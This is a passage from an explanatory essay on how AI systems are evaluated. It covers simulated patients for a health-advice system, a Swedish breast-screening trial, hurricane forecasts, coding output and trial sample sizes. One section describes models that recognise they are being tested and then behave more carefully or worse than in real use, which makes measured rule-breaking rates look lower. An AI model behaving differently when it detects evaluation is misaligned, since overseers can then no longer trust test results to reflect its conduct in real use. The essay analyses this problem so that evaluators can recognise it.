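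For the patient-advice system, the health service could build simulated patients from calls to its night line and check them against a few hundred volunteers. The simulated patients would have to include some who ramble, leave things out or get irritated, because testing only with cooperative patients would make the system look safer than it is.

### When a model recognises a test

Making simulated users more realistic does not help if the model can still tell that they are not real. Test recognition is when a model detects that it is being evaluated. A tidy fictional company or a suspiciously convenient temptation may reveal the test. The model may then behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or treat the situation as a game and behave worse.

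Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 1% of tasks when it believes they are real and in 0.1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $r$ of the test tasks, the measured rate is

$$0.1\% \times r + 1\% \times (1-r).$$

If the model recognises 60% of the tasks ($r = 60\%$), the measured rate is 0.46%, less than half the rate in real use. If the next version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.19%. The new model would appear much safer even though its behaviour in real use had not changed.

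According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a November 2026 review, the model showed more signs of detecting that it was under evaluation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) also reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. The improvement may be real, but a lower rate of bad behaviour on tests is weaker evidence of progress if a model detects more of those tests than its predecessor did.

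Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but it might recognise one without mentioning it. They can also build tests from real material. OpenAI's replay of past ChatGPT conversations should contain fewer clues that it is a test than an invented story would, because the users' messages are genuine. Recognition is probably less of a problem in tests of medical knowledge, since recognising an exam does not supply a missing fact. It is more of a problem in tests of honesty or restraint, where the model could behave either way and the evaluator wants to know what it would do unobserved.

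### Breast screening, hurricanes and software

Results from real use avoid most of these difficulties but have their own. One of the best examples in medicine is a randomised Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the images without AI, without raising more false alarms.

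The trial measured what happened when radiologists used the AI, including whether they believed it, whereas a test on stored images could have measured whether the AI spotted known cancers. The trial also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which required follow-up after the scan. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

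If 100 women have a cancer that surfaces between screenings under the usual method, a detection rate of 73.8% means that screening has found about 282 others. With AI, 88 cancers surface between screenings and screening finds about 363. Screening with AI therefore finds 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer surface before the next screening. The remaining 69 might have appeared later or might never have caused harm. Because finding harmless cancers also raises the detection rate, the trial is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers but weaker evidence about how many women benefit.

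Weather forecasts are much easier to check. A forecaster issues a prediction before the storm arrives, everyone sees where it goes, and the answer cannot leak because it does not exist yet. Michael Lowry reported in September 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts so far that season, by up to 30% five days ahead, and had predicted storm strength about as well.

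Those figures run only to 6 September, a season contains few storms, and forecasts of the same hurricane are not independent tests. But the model was tested on the same storms as its competitors and could not have been trained on the outcomes. For a hurricane forecaster, this is better evidence than a good average score on WeatherBench.

A health service cannot check its advice the way forecasters check a hurricane's predicted path, because advice changes what a patient does, while a forecast does not change where the hurricane goes. If the system sends someone to hospital and the doctors find nothing wrong, the visit may still have been sensible. If it tells someone to stay at home, the service may never learn what happened.

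In software, activity is easy to count and often mistaken for results. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found increases of up to 180% in coding activity with AI, but only 30% in software releases. Downloads did not rise to match. If both increases applied to the same programmers, they would be doing 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much per release.

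Some of the extra code may improve existing products without a new release, and some may lead to releases later, so it is not necessarily worthless. Review could also be holding up releases, since METR found that maintainers would reject many changes that pass automatic tests. Given these figures, a company should not expect 180% more finished software just because its programmers write 180% more code or a coding benchmark shows a similar gain.

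### What a trial costs

Studies with people take longer than automated tests, but some are cheap. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting staff, computing or recruitment fees. They collected the data in less than eight weeks, but the paper appeared 16 months later, when the models were already out of date. A developer that ran the same experiment before a launch could use the results without waiting for a journal to publish them.

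| Method | Usual time | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Hours or days | Many cases under controlled conditions | No people, or only simulated ones |
| Volunteers playing patients | Weeks | How people describe a problem and use the reply | Nobody is ill |
| Supervised use with patients | Months | Real symptoms and real decisions | Supervisors prevent some of the failures |
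| Randomised trial of health outcomes | Often years | Whether patients are better off | The product may have changed by the end |

Researchers cannot ethically let a patient they know is having a heart attack follow bad advice to see what happens. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reduced this danger by studying people who already had an appointment. Google compared a chatbot designed to help them prepare for it with one that had only minimal instructions. The study had ethical approval and informed consent, and ran from November 2025 to May 2026. It could test whether patients were better prepared, but not the quality of advice on whether to see a doctor at all.

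Supervision is another safeguard. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six. With 98 patients and no stops, the true rate of conversations needing a stop could still be about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a nurse would have needed fewer corrections.

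Rare but serious mistakes require much larger trials. Suppose the health service wants to know whether its system misses 3% of emergencies when the telephone nurses miss 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, a common approximation gives the number of emergencies needed in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.04 \times 0.96}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}540.$$

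If one enquiry in 100 is an emergency, each group needs about 154,000 enquiries. A service that handles 1,000 a night would need about ten months, during which its supplier might update the model several times. Volunteers playing emergency patients could provide the same number of cases much sooner, but they could not show how frightened people behave.

Waiting for a perfect trial also has a drawback, because people already use these products. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. A quick experiment with volunteers could find the worst problems in a product while a longer study of patients continues.

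### Comparing a test score with later performance

Few studies seem to check predictive validity by comparing a system's test score with its later performance in use. The Swedish trial measured AI in use but was not designed to test a benchmark's predictions, and Bean and colleagues compared exam results with role-play rather than with real patients. OpenAI's replay of past conversations comes closest, since the company checked its predictions against live use.

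Live results from one product can show whether a test predicts the right failure rate, but checking whether it ranks competing products correctly requires live results from several of them. Companies would have to test the version they release, record the score before launch and then count failures using the test's definition. Otherwise, a change to the product or to the definition of a failure could explain any difference between the score and the live results.

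The health service could do this for its own system. Suppose the test before launch predicts that the system will miss 5% of emergencies. In 20 nights, the service would receive about 200 emergency enquiries. If the system missed 20 of them, its miss rate in use would be 10%, give or take about four points, so the predicted rate was too low. Three weeks would be enough to discover an error of that size, while a trial comparing the system with the nurses might take most of a year.

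Finding the 20 would be hard, because patients who follow bad advice and stay at home do not report it as a mistake. The service would need permission to link enquiries to hospital and death records, and staff would have to telephone a random sample of the people the system had told to wait. Without that follow-up, the live record would leave out many of the emergencies the system missed.
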